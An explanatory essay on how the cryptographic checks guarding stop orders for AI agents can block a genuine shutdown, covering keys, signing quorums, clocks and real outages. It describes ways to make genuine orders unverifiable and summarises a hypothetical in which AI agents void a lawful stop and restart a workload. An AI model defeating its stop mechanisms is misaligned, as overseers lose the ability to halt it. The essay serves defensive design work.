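# How breaking the verification of stop orders can block a genuine shutdown

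## How a signed stop order is checked, and what happens when the check fails

A stop order is a message telling a running computer system to shut down or halt its work. Some systems obey any stop order they receive, while others first check that the order is genuine, meaning that it came from someone entitled to give it. The component that checks the order, called the verifier, protects the system from saboteurs, pranksters and stray messages, but it also adds a way for a shutdown to fail. If something damages the keys, clocks or services that the verifier depends on, the verifier refuses a genuine order and the system keeps running, which is called a blocked stop. The opposite error is a false stop, a shutdown that nobody entitled to order it wanted.

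Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced a US bill that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches* that a switch can sit at many levels, from the power supply of one chip to network connections and software. Whoever has technical control at the relevant level, who may not be the developer, carries out the order. The official who gives the order, the firm that carries it out and the machine that must stop may therefore be connected only by a message, and someone has to be able to tell whether that message is genuine.

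The law gives little guidance on who may send a stop order. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. The EU's AI Act requires a "stop" button or a similar procedure for high-risk systems, but doesn't specify who may order a suspension. An engineer configuring a verifier must therefore give it a list of authorized people, or of their keys, before the first emergency.

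### Why stop orders need checking

Anyone can press the red button beside an escalator, and nothing verifies the order. Perez uses it to show that even the simplest stop fails in two ways. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a Massachusetts station, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button; he died ten days later. Someone can also press the button for no reason, and the sudden halt can injure riders. That risk is tolerable on an escalator because the person pressing the button has to stand next to it, but a system that takes stop orders over a network lacks that protection.

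Freight trains are an example of a system that accepts remote commands without authentication. A device on the last car receives brake commands by radio from the front of the train. In July 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that the radio link relied on a checksum, a short calculation that catches garbled messages. Anyone can compute a checksum, so a correct one is no evidence of who sent the command. CISA's *ICS Advisory* rated the flaw 8.1 out of 10 for severity. An attacker could send their own brake commands. *CISA Issues EoT, HoT Device Advisory*, by Luczak, quotes the agency as saying this could cause the train to stop suddenly or its brakes to fail.

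AI agents face a further difficulty because they read text from many sources and may mistake any of it for an instruction. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), a design for controlling robots directed by a language model, covers attacks that use false emergency messages. In these attacks, a printed sign or a spoken warning tells the robot to stop or return to base. An attacker who repeats the trick can keep the robot idle indefinitely without doing anything physically dangerous. To prevent this, the design gives authority only to messages with a valid signature.

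### One order, from the operator to the agent

Suppose an AI agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database and has begun deleting the wrong ones. The engineer on duty decides to stop it, and her software writes a short structured message containing the agent's name, the instruction to stop, the time, and an identifier that no earlier order has used. The layout has to be exact because the signature is computed from the message's bytes. If two programs wrote the same order with different spacing, they would produce different bytes, and a signature made by one would fail verification in the other.

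The software then signs the message. A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked numbers called keys. The engineer keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. Signing combines the private key with the message to produce a short string (64 bytes in Ed25519, a widely used scheme). Anyone with the public key can test whether the string fits the message, but nobody can make a fitting string without the private key in any realistic amount of computing time. If a single character of the order changes on the way, the test fails. According to Chepuri and Srivastava, a valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the key approved the message and that nobody altered it afterwards. It does not show that the message was a good idea or that the holder obtained the key honestly.

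The order now reaches the verifier, which should be out of the agent's reach. The verifier first checks that every required field is present and readable, then checks who signed the order. It may not already have the engineer's public key, so the order carries a certificate, a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person. A second certificate may confirm the key of whoever issued the first. This certificate chain must end at a trust anchor, a public key or root certificate that the verifier accepts without further proof because someone installed it there in advance. If the chain is valid, the verifier can trust the engineer's public key and uses it to test the signature.

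The verifier then makes three more checks. First, it confirms that the order names this agent. Second, it runs a freshness check, which uses the time, a counter or a random challenge to detect an old order that someone recorded and is sending again. This check is needed because the signature on a recorded order is still valid. Third, it checks whether the engineer may order a stop today, often by querying an authorization service, an online service that keeps a record of who currently holds that right. Some systems also require a quorum, meaning that several authorized people must sign the same order. If all of this succeeds, the verifier passes the order on and the agent stops.

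Real designs differ more in the order of the checks than in what they check. The gate that Chepuri and Srivastava built for signed robot missions checks the certificate, the signature, the format and expiry time, the state of the mission's unique number, the identity of the robot, and whether the mission permits the proposed action. Failing any of these checks leads to rejection. The gate checks approvals last and requests any that are missing.

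### Six checks joined by "and"

Acceptance is a conjunction: the order passes only if every check passes. If C₁ to C₆ stand for the six checks above (format, certificate chain, signature, addressee, freshness and authority), then

accept = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ C₃ ∧ C₄ ∧ C₅ ∧ C₆,

where ∧ means "and". Suppose that each check handles a genuine order correctly 99.9% of the time and that their failures are independent. The chance that a genuine order gets through all six is 0.999⁶, or about 0.994. The verifier then refuses about 6 genuine orders in every 1,000, although no single check refuses more than 1. For small failure rates the rule of thumb is simply to add them up. To bring the total back down to 1 in 1,000, each of the six checks would have to fail no more than about once in 6,000 orders.

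Whether the checks fail independently matters much less than whether a fault lasts. If the checks share a server and tend to fail together, the overall failure rate falls, but it always stays between 1 and 6 in 1,000. The engineer can send the order again, but this helps only if the fault is temporary. If the second attempt is independent of the first, both fail only about 36 times in a million.

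An adversary produces the second kind of fault by deliberately breaking one check so that the order is refused. That makes one factor in the product zero, so the whole product is zero even if the other five checks work perfectly. The figure of 6 in 1,000 describes ordinary days and is almost useless for estimating the risk on a day when someone is working against the stop.

Because a stop order must pass all six checks, a forger has to get past every one, while a blocker only has to make a genuine order fail one and can choose whichever is least protected. Adding a seventh check makes forgery harder but gives the blocker another target. Designers who think only about forgery will keep adding checks, since each one looks like an improvement.

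Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, built and tested a verifier for AI agents with six failure codes that list its grounds for refusal. It checks decisions that a named person signs after an agent has halted because its monitoring has persistently failed. The person can let the agent resume, refuse resumption, or recalibrate it. These decisions are not stop orders, but a signed stop order would have to pass much the same tests. The right-hand column below gives, for each code, a fault that would cause the same refusal of a genuine stop order.

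| Failure code | What the verifier found | Fault that would block a genuine stop order |
|---|---|---|
| INVALID_SIGNATURE | The signature does not fit the public key on file for the signer | The file holds the wrong public key |
| PRINCIPAL_NOT_FOUND | The named signer is not in the registry | The signer's entry is missing |
| PRINCIPAL_REVOKED | The signer had lost authority by the time of the message | The registry holds a false revocation date |
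| REPLAY | The time stamp lies outside the accepted window | One of the two clocks is wrong |
| DUPLICATE_EVENT_ID | The verifier has already accepted a message with this identifier | The list of used identifiers contains a false entry |
| MALFORMED | The message does not have the expected form | Sender and verifier use different versions of the format |

Fernandez also tested the verifier with injected faults. In one test, the registry held a wrong public key for a signer called Alice, and the verifier received 1,000 decisions signed with Alice's real key. It refused all 1,000 with the code INVALID_SIGNATURE. Fernandez counts this as a success, and for permission to resume it is one, since nothing false got in. If the messages had been stop orders, that one bad entry would have blocked all 1,000. In a clock test with a window of 300 seconds, the verifier accepted every message whose time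 stamp was 299 seconds off and refused every message whose time stamp was 301 seconds off. These were simulated faults in one author's software, so the tests don't measure how often a registry or a clock goes wrong, but they show that the verifier can refuse every affected message when one does.

### Fail-secure, fail-safe and fail-closed

Security engineers call a gate fail-closed if it refuses whatever it cannot verify. Refusing is cautious when the request is to do something. *Faramesh* (2026), a control layer that rules on the actions AI agents propose, works this way. If the component that makes the rulings crashes, times out or loses its connection, the default answer is DENY, so the agent does not send the payment or move the file. Its designers call this fail-secure.

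The same rule has the opposite effect on a stop order. If the software rejects the engineer's order because it cannot verify it, the agent keeps deleting records. In the first case rejection means that nothing happens, but here it means that everything carries on. The term "fail-closed" therefore leaves out what an overseer most needs to know, which is the state the system ends up in. "Fail-secure" and "fail-safe" specify that state. Applied to stop orders, a fail-secure design ignores an order it cannot verify and keeps running, while a fail-safe design stops when verification is lost.

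Engineers of dangerous machinery have long preferred fail-safe designs. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of stop controls in software frameworks for AI agents, traces this principle through standards such as IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems and ISO 10218 for industrial robots. In that tradition, a stop command is "a hard guarantee, not a request", and the power to hazardous equipment is off by default.

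Research on authorization has put more weight on rejecting invalid commands than on accepting valid ones. Chepuri and Srivastava prove that their gate is sound, meaning that it accepts only what a valid signed mission permits, and complete, meaning that it accepts everything that meets the conditions. They treat soundness as the security property and completeness as a matter of usefulness, because a gate that rejects everything is secure but pointless. For a stop order, completeness becomes the security property, because a gate that rejects a genuine order leaves the system running. Their proofs also assume that the adversary cannot alter the gate, the clock or the registry of missions. That is a normal assumption for a paper about forged missions, but it rules out the damage that would make a genuine stop order fail.

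The design avoids the danger of refusing everything. The gate fails closed for ordinary actions, but because the gate, the clock or the network may be down, the design allows a small set of emergency actions authorized beforehand, including stopping motion and asking for human help. This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on someone having decided in advance that stopping is the harmless choice.

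Stopping when the check fails is often the safe choice, but not always. Perez notes that an abrupt shutdown of a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to take the process down in sequence. A fail-safe design also lets anyone who can break the verifier cause a false stop without forging an order. The choice between stopping and continuing depends on which error does more harm in the system at hand. For an agent that is deleting customer records, a few lost hours of work seem minor by comparison. Later designs make the choice less stark, for instance by using a lease, a permission to run that expires unless someone renews it.

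### Three ways to defeat a stop

An attacker who forges orders can cause a false stop, as with the train brakes, or undo a genuine stop if the system accepts signed instructions to resume. Signatures protect well against forgery. In Fernandez's trials, the verifier caught all 1,800 messages with a forged signature, an altered field, a substituted signer or a stale time stamp.

An attacker can instead cut the channel so that the order never arrives. Cryptography can't help, because the system receives nothing to verify. The sender may still notice a problem, because the system normally acknowledges orders and this one gets no reply.

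The remaining way to block a shutdown is to let genuine orders arrive but make them unverifiable. The attacker doesn't need a private key or have to interfere with the network. A wrong public key, a wrong clock or an unreachable authorization service is enough to make the check reject a genuine order. In Fernandez's tests, a forged signature and a genuine signature checked against the wrong public key produced the same code, INVALID_SIGNATURE, so an operator reading the log could easily conclude that the verifier had just blocked an attack.

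MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, has a broader category for such attacks on industrial systems, called Inhibit Response Function. It covers attempts to keep safety, protection, quality-assurance and operator-intervention functions from responding to a failure, a hazard or an unsafe state. CISA uses the same definition. The listed techniques include blocking command messages, which cuts the channel, and forcing a device to restart or shut down, which amounts to a false stop. Another, Change Credential, means altering passwords or other credentials so that operators and emergency responders cannot get in. This comes closest to making genuine orders unverifiable, though no technique on the list specifically mentions the verification of stop orders.

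MITRE also notes that protective functions are dormant most of the time, so a plant's reporting can look normal after someone has tampered with them. This applies especially to a verifier for stop orders, which may go months without receiving a genuine one. If it broke in March, the first sign could be that it rejects a genuine order in October, when someone needs the agent to stop.

A stop order can be voided without breaking any cryptography. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes a hypothetical computing facility that five AI agents operate under a government's authority. The government has lawfully stopped a dangerous workload, but the facility's rules void a stop if its issuer is flagged as anomalous. One agent uses emergency powers to designate the workload as critical. A second, responsible for cyber defence, flags the official who issued the stop because that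 official is missing from the emergency command roster. A third, responsible for keeping critical services running, restarts the workload. Each agent acts within its permissions, and none could have defeated the stop alone. The flag changes the official's standing but would leave any signature on the order valid.

Sahoo and Shenk worked the case out by hand, without code or experiment, so it shows what such rules would permit but not how likely the sequence is. In their model, the official record still shows the stop as accepted after the flag has voided it. When the officials discover the running workload and order it stopped again, the new order halts every copy they know of, but the agents that keep services available keep disregarding the stop for as long as the flag remains.

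## Signing keys and the number of people who must sign

The official in Sahoo and Shenk's example lost the authority to order a stop but still had a working key. Damage to the keys also blocks a stop order, whether it affects the sender's key or the receiver's.

The weak point at the sending end is the signer's private key. An engineer may lose the smart card that holds it, wipe the laptop that holds the only copy, or refuse to sign. In each case, the verifier has no valid order to accept. The problem becomes clear by the time she is due to sign, and a colleague who has a key may be able to sign instead.

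At the receiving end, the weak point is the verifier's record of trusted keys, which contains the trust anchors and, in some designs, the public key of every signer. Someone can delete an entry, replace it with a different key, or overwrite the whole file with an old copy. The engineer gets no warning, because her own key still produces correct signatures. In Fernandez's test, one wrong entry was enough to block everything that one signer sent. If the damaged entry is a trust anchor, the verifier refuses everyone whose certificate chain leads to it. (An expired certificate can have the same effect without anyone touching the record.)

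Deleting a key only blocks orders, but an attacker who replaces it with their own public key can also sign orders that the verifier will accept, including an order to restart.

### The key that Microsoft removed by mistake

A deleted key caused a large outage at Microsoft on 15 March 2021. Azure Active Directory handled log-ins for Microsoft's cloud products and for many applications from other companies. When a user logged in, it issued a token, a short signed statement of who the user was. The application checked the signature using key information that Microsoft published.

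An automated system removed old keys from the published list on a schedule. In the weeks before the outage, Microsoft had marked one key "retain" because a complicated migration between clouds still needed it. Microsoft's *Preliminary RCA* (2021), a first root cause analysis, traces the outage to a bug that made the system ignore the mark and remove the key. Applications began to pick up the new list at 19:00 UTC. They then rejected tokens signed with the removed key, even though the tokens were genuine and their signatures mathematically correct, and users could no longer get in.

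Microsoft put the key back on the list at 21:05, but the outage continued because applications keep their own copies of the list and refresh them at different times. Some storage services didn't recover until 09:25 the next morning. A verifier that stores a copy of its trusted keys could lag in the same way, so an operator who has repaired the master list can't assume that a stop order will now go through.

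Microsoft was already introducing a backup authentication service, but it did not help because checking the tokens it issued still depended on the damaged list. Similarly, a company's spare signing key for stop orders would not help if the verifier's record had failed.

The company was also partway through adding safeguards to its process for changing keys. The first phase, already finished, protected the addition of keys. The second, due in the middle of the year, would protect their removal. Protecting additions first makes sense when the main worry is an intruder adding a false key, but for stop orders a careless removal is at least as dangerous.

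### Operators locked out of water plants and buildings

Attackers can make such changes on purpose, as they did to water utilities across the United States in late July 2026. They targeted programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice published with the Environmental Protection Agency, describes attacks on two Rockwell Automation models that utilities had left exposed to the internet. The attackers changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, and the utilities could no longer monitor the equipment or, in some cases, control it. Some controllers had never had a password until the attackers set one, according to *Ongoing Threat Activity Targeting PLCs* (2026), a bulletin from WaterISAC, the water sector's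 information-sharing body.

By 30 July, utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI. SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA* reported that CISA later counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems attacked in July, and that earlier reports had mentioned 12 states. These figures include many attacks that did not interrupt anyone's water. In Minnesota, where attackers hit more than 30 systems, the state's IT agency called a system "impacted" if investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not service was affected.

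The FBI heard of lost pressure and flooding in some places, and CISA (2026) heard of boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, the attack shut down the well and the treatment plant. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that for a time the town had only the water in its tower. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that workers restored the flow within a couple of hours by taking manual control of the pump. In Plymouth, a city of about 80,000, crews kept the system running throughout and had its communications back by the Tuesday afternoon.

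US intelligence agencies judged that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). A group called CyberAv3ngers claimed responsibility for attacks on US infrastructure, though WaterISAC cautioned that such a claim proves little. MITRE's *Change Credential* (2023), the catalogue entry for this technique, now lists the group as having used it to lock out operators.

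Restoring the water supply was often quicker than recovering the controller. Rockwell Automation's (2026) recovery instructions for controllers with an unknown password require someone to go to the device, and the reset that clears the password also erases the program. A utility could reload the program only if it had kept a copy elsewhere. Even a copy needs checking, since at least one organization found that somebody had altered the program files on its controllers.

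An earlier series of attacks shows how long a lockout can last when no such reset exists. In October 2021 a German engineering firm asked Limes Security, a specialist in industrial systems, for help with an office building whose lights, shutters and motion detectors had stopped responding. The devices used KNX, a building-automation standard common in Europe, which lets an installer set a key that anyone must enter before changing a device. MITRE notes that the installers had left this key unset. Attackers had wiped three-quarters of the devices and locked them with a key of their own.

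Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) reports that staff worked the lights from the central circuit breakers for several weeks. The manufacturers couldn't retrieve the key. Replacing the components would have cost more than $100,000, according to *House of Br1cks*, a presentation by Limes investigator Eberstaller. The Limes team eventually found the attackers' key in the memory of one of the locked devices, and the firm had the building working again within half an hour of entering it. Recovery would have been much harder if the attackers had used a different key on each device instead of one key for all of them.

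The makers of KNX had warned customers about this. They explain on their support pages that nobody can reset a forgotten key from outside, because allowing that would make the protection meaningless. CISA's *KNX Protocol* (2023) nevertheless treats the lockout as a vulnerability, an "overly restrictive account lockout mechanism", and warns that users may lose access permanently. In July 2026 inside.lighting (2026) reported that the attacks were continuing and that no software patch existed, because the weakness is in the standard itself.

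### What carries over from passwords to signatures

None of these attacks involved a signature or a stop order. A password is a secret that the operator and the device share, whereas a verifier needs only the signer's public key, which isn't secret. But a controller compares the password it receives with a stored one, much as a verifier tests a signature against a stored public key. In both cases, whoever can rewrite the stored value decides whom the device will obey, without guessing or stealing the rightful operator's password or private key.

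A controller without a password accepts the first one that anybody sets. A verifier has the same weakness if it leaves the factory with no trust anchor and adopts the first one it receives, and the weakness lasts until its owner installs a key. An owner who doesn't plan to use signed orders may see no harm in not installing one, just as the people who installed the German light switches must have seen no harm in not setting a password.

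Recovery would differ from the Limes case, where the team got back in because the device held the attackers' secret. A verifier holds no private key, so searching its memory would not give investigators a way to sign orders that it accepts. They wouldn't need a private key if they could safely write to the record, because they could easily restore the engineer's entry from any copy of her public key. Without that access, restoring her entry would be close to impossible.

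Braham's pump and treatment plant stopped, whereas a blocked stop order leaves a system running. Several of the water utilities recovered by switching to manual control, and the FBI found that the damage depended partly on whether a utility could do this. For software running on many machines, the nearest equivalent to manual control is cutting the power or the network connection, which requires the operators to know where every copy is running.

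The new network addresses did a separate kind of damage, which was to cut the channel between the operators and the controllers.

### How many signatures to require

If only one engineer can sign a stop order, losing one key blocks the stop and stealing one key causes a false stop. Organizations often deal with the second danger by requiring a quorum. Suppose that n people hold keys and that an order counts only if at least k of them sign it. A forger then has to compromise k signers. A blocker has to leave fewer than k people able to sign. If m signers are missing, n − m remain, and the order fails once n − m is smaller than k. The smallest number of missing signers that blocks an order is therefore

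m = n − k + 1.

The number of signatures a forger must obtain and the number of signers a blocker must stop always add up to n + 1, where n is the number of people in the group. If the group's size is fixed, requiring one more signature means the blocker has to stop one fewer person. Making both forging and blocking harder requires a larger group.

Availability on an ordinary day follows from the same counting. If each signer is reachable and able to sign with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of assembling a quorum is the sum, for every i from k to n, of

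C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. Take 2-of-3 with p = 0.95. All three signers are available with probability 0.95³, or 0.857, and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or 0.135. The total is 0.993. The same formula gives the chance that a forger has enough keys, with p now standing for the chance that a given key has leaked. The last column of the table assumes 1%, a figure chosen only for comparison.

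| Rule | Signers a forger must compromise | Missing signers that block an order | Genuine order succeeds, each signer available 95% of the time | Forger has enough keys, each key leaked with a chance of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 85.7% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 99.3% | about 1 in 3,400 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 99.9% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 | 99.997% | about 1 in 1,000 |

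If each signer is available 95% of the time, a genuine stop fails about one time in seven when all three must sign, compared with one time in twenty when a single signer is enough. Requiring all three also gives each of them a veto, which matters if one of them would rather keep the system running. The 3-of-5 rule does better than 2-of-3 in every column, but it requires two more people to guard a key and answer the phone at night.

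The percentages depend heavily on the assumption that signers are unavailable independently. Five engineers at the same company may all lose access when its log-in service fails, or be on the same flight home from a conference. If such events make everyone unavailable 1% of the time, no quorum rule can succeed more than 99% of the time, however many signers it has. Spreading keys across offices, devices and time zones then helps more than adding a sixth signer.

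A lost key is also worse than a missed phone call, because it affects every stop order until someone replaces it. If one of three signers has lost her key, a 2-of-3 rule becomes 2-of-2, and its success rate falls from 99.3% to about 90%. Under 3-of-5, the same loss leaves 3-of-4, which still succeeds 98.6% of the time. Both systems keep working after the first loss, so people may not notice how much less reliable they have become.

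The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many of the world's leading experts on keys, could not decrypt the result of its 2025 online election because one of its three trustees lost his private key. Each trustee held part of the key material needed to decrypt the tally, and all three had to contribute so that no two of them could secretly read the votes or the result. Gutmann (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, reproduced the announcement in which the association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said the result was technically impossible to obtain.

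The keys in this election decrypted votes and did not sign orders, but a 3-of-3 rule has the same effect in both cases. All three keyholders must collude to cheat, and any one of them can block the process. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers had considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reported that they moved to a 2-of-3 rule for the second vote. A reader of his blog asked whether two trustees could now collude, and they could. Another reader proposed a 3-of-5 rule, which would still have stopped two trustees from cheating and would have allowed for the loss of two keys.

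Voting in the first election closed on 16 November, and the second ran from 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025). The association was able to repeat the vote, but the mistake embarrassed it and delayed the result by about five weeks. An engineer whose agent is deleting customer records can't wait that long for a replacement key.

A quorum protects only against problems with the signers. If someone empties the verifier's record of trusted keys, the verifier will reject signatures from all five signers, and a blocker no longer needs to stop n − k + 1 of them from signing. The required number k is usually a stored setting as well. Changing it from 3 to 6 in a system with five signers would block every future order while leaving all the keys intact.

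### Remedies and their costs

The simplest protection against a lost private key is a reserve key that its owner keeps offline, perhaps in a safe in another building. The verifier must already have the matching public key on record, since an emergency is a bad time to introduce a new one. A reserve key that counts as a separate signer raises n but not k. Adding one to a 2-of-3 rule makes it 2-of-4, so a blocker must take out three keys instead of two. But the number of key pairs a forger could use to issue an order also rises, from three to six. A key in a safe is also slow to fetch and may be unreadable after a few years. Rockwell Automation recommends a managed password vault for controller passwords so that their owners don't lose access. A vault is quicker to open than a safe, but if all the signers use the same one, an outage can stop them all from signing.

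The verifier's own record needs a different defence. An AI agent with administrator rights on the machine that stores the trust anchors could change them, by accident during a clean-up or on purpose. Designers can prevent this by keeping the anchors in memory that the running system can read but not write to, or on a separate machine where the agent has no account. Some industrial controllers already have a similar protection, a switch with a "run" position that blocks changes to the program and settings. The FBI advises utilities to leave the switch in that position except during updates. It also warns them to check the contents first, because the switch will lock in whatever is there, and the same warning applies to keys.

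Write protection makes legitimate changes slower. If a signer's key is stolen and removing it from the record requires a visit to the data centre, the verifier will keep accepting that key until someone gets there. With machines in forty locations, the visits could take weeks. One compromise is to lock only the trust anchors, which rarely change, and use them to certify the everyday signing keys. The everyday keys can then change without a visit, but anyone who can tamper with the record of everyday keys can still block a stop.

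Where keys must be changeable remotely, the verifier can require the old key to sign the instruction that installs the new one. This keeps strangers out, but if only the old key is accepted, a lost key cannot be replaced. In the KNX case, requiring the current key for any change would have protected the building if the installers had set a key first, but because the attackers set theirs, the rule kept everyone else from changing it. Accepting a quorum of the other signers as an alternative to the old key lets colleagues replace a lost key, but it also lets a forger who has collected enough keys replace everyone else's and shut the real signers out permanently. The quorum for changing keys should therefore be at least as high as the quorum for any other instruction.

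The same rule should cover removals and changes to k. Microsoft's outage suggests also running an independent check before any removal, and blocking the removal if the remaining keys could no longer form a quorum. The check must count only keys that people can actually use, which excludes those of people who have left the company. It also needs an exception for stolen keys, because letting a known thief keep signing power would be worse than losing the quorum. Alerts on every key change help catch what these rules miss.

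Operators still need an emergency way to regain access if too many keys are lost at once. Rockwell's reset is a reasonable model because it requires a person at the device and wipes the program, so a remote intruder can't quietly use it. The equivalent for a verifier would be a reset that halts the agent before anyone can install new trust anchors. An attacker who reached the machine could then cause a false stop, but couldn't use the reset to keep the agent running under new keys.

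Stopping an agent and restarting it can require different numbers of signers. Suppose five people hold keys, any two can stop the agent, and three must agree before it runs again. A stop is then blocked only if at least four signers are missing, and a forger needs three stolen keys to restart the agent. With the table's figures, a genuine stop succeeds 99.997% of the time, and a forger has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of holding enough keys to restart the agent. A company that fears delay more than false stops could let any one of the five stop the agent. A blocker would then have to keep all five from signing, but the chance that a forger could stop the agent rises to almost 5%, because one leaked key is enough.

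A low stop quorum leads to more false stops. An attacker who has stolen enough keys to order a stop can use them again an hour after every restart, each time forcing three people to meet and sign. Letting the restart quorum suspend suspect keys is a sensible response, but it also lets the quorum take away someone's right to order a stop. The agents in Sahoo and Shenk's example defeated the official by taking away that right. Suspending a key should therefore need as many signatures as a restart, and the agent should stay halted until the remaining signers have shown that they can still stop it.

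## Clocks and protection against replayed orders

An attacker who replays a recorded stop order can cause a false stop without stealing any keys. To guard against this, the verifier checks that each order is fresh, usually by comparing the order's timestamp with its own clock. It also needs the clock to check certificates, which are valid only between two dates. If the clock is wrong, the verifier may refuse a genuine order even though all the keys are intact.

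### A five-minute order and a clock that is an hour fast

Suppose stop orders for the agent deleting customer records expire five minutes after signing. The engineer signs one at 14:00:00, and it arrives two seconds later. The verifier's clock is an hour fast and reads 15:00:02, which is past the order's expiry time of 14:05:00, so the verifier refuses the order and the agent keeps deleting. Signing a new order doesn't help, because that one is also an hour old by the verifier's clock when it arrives.

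The age that the verifier calculates is d + e, where d is the delivery time and e is how far its clock is ahead of the sender's. It accepts the order if

0 ≤ d + e ≤ L,

where L is the greatest age allowed. Here d + e is 3,602 seconds and L is 300. If the verifier's clock were an hour slow instead, the age would come out as −3,598 seconds, and the order would seem to come from the future. A verifier that follows the formula refuses it. One that ignores the lower limit accepts it, but also accepts recordings up to 65 minutes old.

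Only the difference between the clocks matters, so a slow clock on the engineer's laptop has the same effect on that engineer's orders as a fast clock at the verifier. If the laptop's clock is wrong, a colleague whose laptop has the correct time can still stop the agent, but an error at the verifier blocks everyone.

The log may not make the cause obvious. In Fernandez's verifier, a clock error of an hour would produce the code REPLAY and look like a series of replay attacks. Logging both the order's timestamp and the verifier's clock time would be more useful. A difference of exactly one hour suggests a wrong time-zone setting, and until someone corrects it, the engineer could sign an order stamped an hour ahead.

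*Attacking the Network Time Protocol* (Malhotra, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) lists how far an attacker would have to move a clock to undermine various services: years for the certificates that protect websites, but minutes for Kerberos, the login system used in Windows networks. Microsoft's *How to configure the Windows Time service against a large time offset* gives Kerberos's default tolerance as five minutes. A stop order that expires after five minutes is equally sensitive to clock errors, while the certificate that comes with it would usually still be valid if the clock were wrong by an hour.

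### The time servers that went back to 2000

Most computers set their clocks using the Network Time Protocol (NTP), in which a client asks a server for the time. On 19 November 2012, two important servers at the US Naval Observatory began giving the year as 2000. The observatory's timekeepers put the error between 21:07 and 21:59 UTC, in a reply forwarded to other network operators in *NTP issues from 11/19/2012* (Guldenschuh, 2012). According to *Behind the Random NTP Bizarreness of Incorrect Year Being Set* (Bambenek, 2012), a server had somehow gone back to 2000 after a reboot.

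The error spread to domain controllers, the servers that check logins on Windows networks. *Revenge of Y2K and Other News* (Stephens, 2012) reported that the clocks on many Microsoft customers' controllers had gone back to 2000. *Fixing When Your Domain Traveled Back In Time* (Morowczynski, 2012) explained that the worst-hit networks had controllers running Windows Server 2003, which by default accepted a time change of any size. Kerberos logins failed, and users opening a file on a server could get the message "access is denied".

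Correcting the clocks did not always fix the problem. Domain controllers copy account data to one another and stop if a partner has been out of contact for longer than a set limit, by default 60 or 180 days. Some controllers had recorded November 2000 as the date of their last successful copy. Once their clocks returned to 2012, the gap appeared to be twelve years, and copying stopped until administrators overrode the limit. A verifier that stores the time of the last order it accepted could have a similar problem after someone corrects its clock.

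Later versions of Windows Server ignored time changes of more than 48 hours. That limit would have prevented the change to the year 2000, but it would still allow the one-hour error that blocks a stop order valid for five minutes. With a limit of one hour, though, Morowczynski notes that a computer set to the wrong time zone could not correct itself. The limit also doesn't protect a machine while it is starting up, which is one reason he told administrators not to reboot straight away.

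### How far to trust network time

An NTP client records when it sends its request (T₁) and when the answer arrives (T₄). The server adds the times at which it received the request (T₂) and replied (T₃). The client then estimates how far the server's clock is ahead of its own:

θ = ½[(T₂ − T₁) + (T₃ − T₄)].

If a verifier's clock is an hour fast, both brackets come to about −3,600 seconds, so applying θ sets the clock back by about an hour. Anyone who can change T₂ and T₃ in transit can also change θ.

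Even an accurate reply from a time server may take a long time to correct the clock. NTP software usually makes the correction gradually, because sudden jumps can disrupt other programs. APNIC's *Securing NTP* (2026) gives a typical rate of half a millisecond per second. At that rate, removing an hour's error would take 83 days, and for the first 76 of them the verifier would reject any order valid for only five minutes. An operator who finds an error this large should set the clock in one step and then check that it has moved.

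Malhotra and colleagues began reporting weaknesses in NTP to software makers in August 2015. An attacker on the route between client and server could move the client's clock by hours or years, most easily when the client was starting up. An attacker anywhere on the internet could stop many clients from updating their clocks, though software makers quickly fixed the easiest version of this attack. Stopping the updates is a slow way to block a stop order, because a clock that gains one second a day takes about 300 days to drift past a five-minute window.

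NTP already had a way to authenticate time messages, but few people used it. The US standards agency NIST gave out keys only to users who registered by post or fax. Even with authentication, an attacker could hold a client's clock at one fixed time by replaying authenticated messages, as Malhotra and Goldberg showed in *Attacking NTP's Authenticated Broadcast Mode*. If an attacker held a verifier's clock at nine in the morning, a stop order signed at two that afternoon would appear to be dated five hours in the future.

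Network Time Security (NTS), a standard since 2020, protects against forged and replayed time messages. The client first obtains keys over an encrypted connection, and every later answer carries a tag that only the holder of those keys could have computed. Adoption has been slow. APNIC found that only three countries, Sweden, Brazil and Germany, appeared to offer NTS as a public service. Trifecta Tech Foundation's *Blog posts for Pendulum*, from an organization that develops NTP software, stated in February 2026 that people still generally used NTP "completely unprotected".

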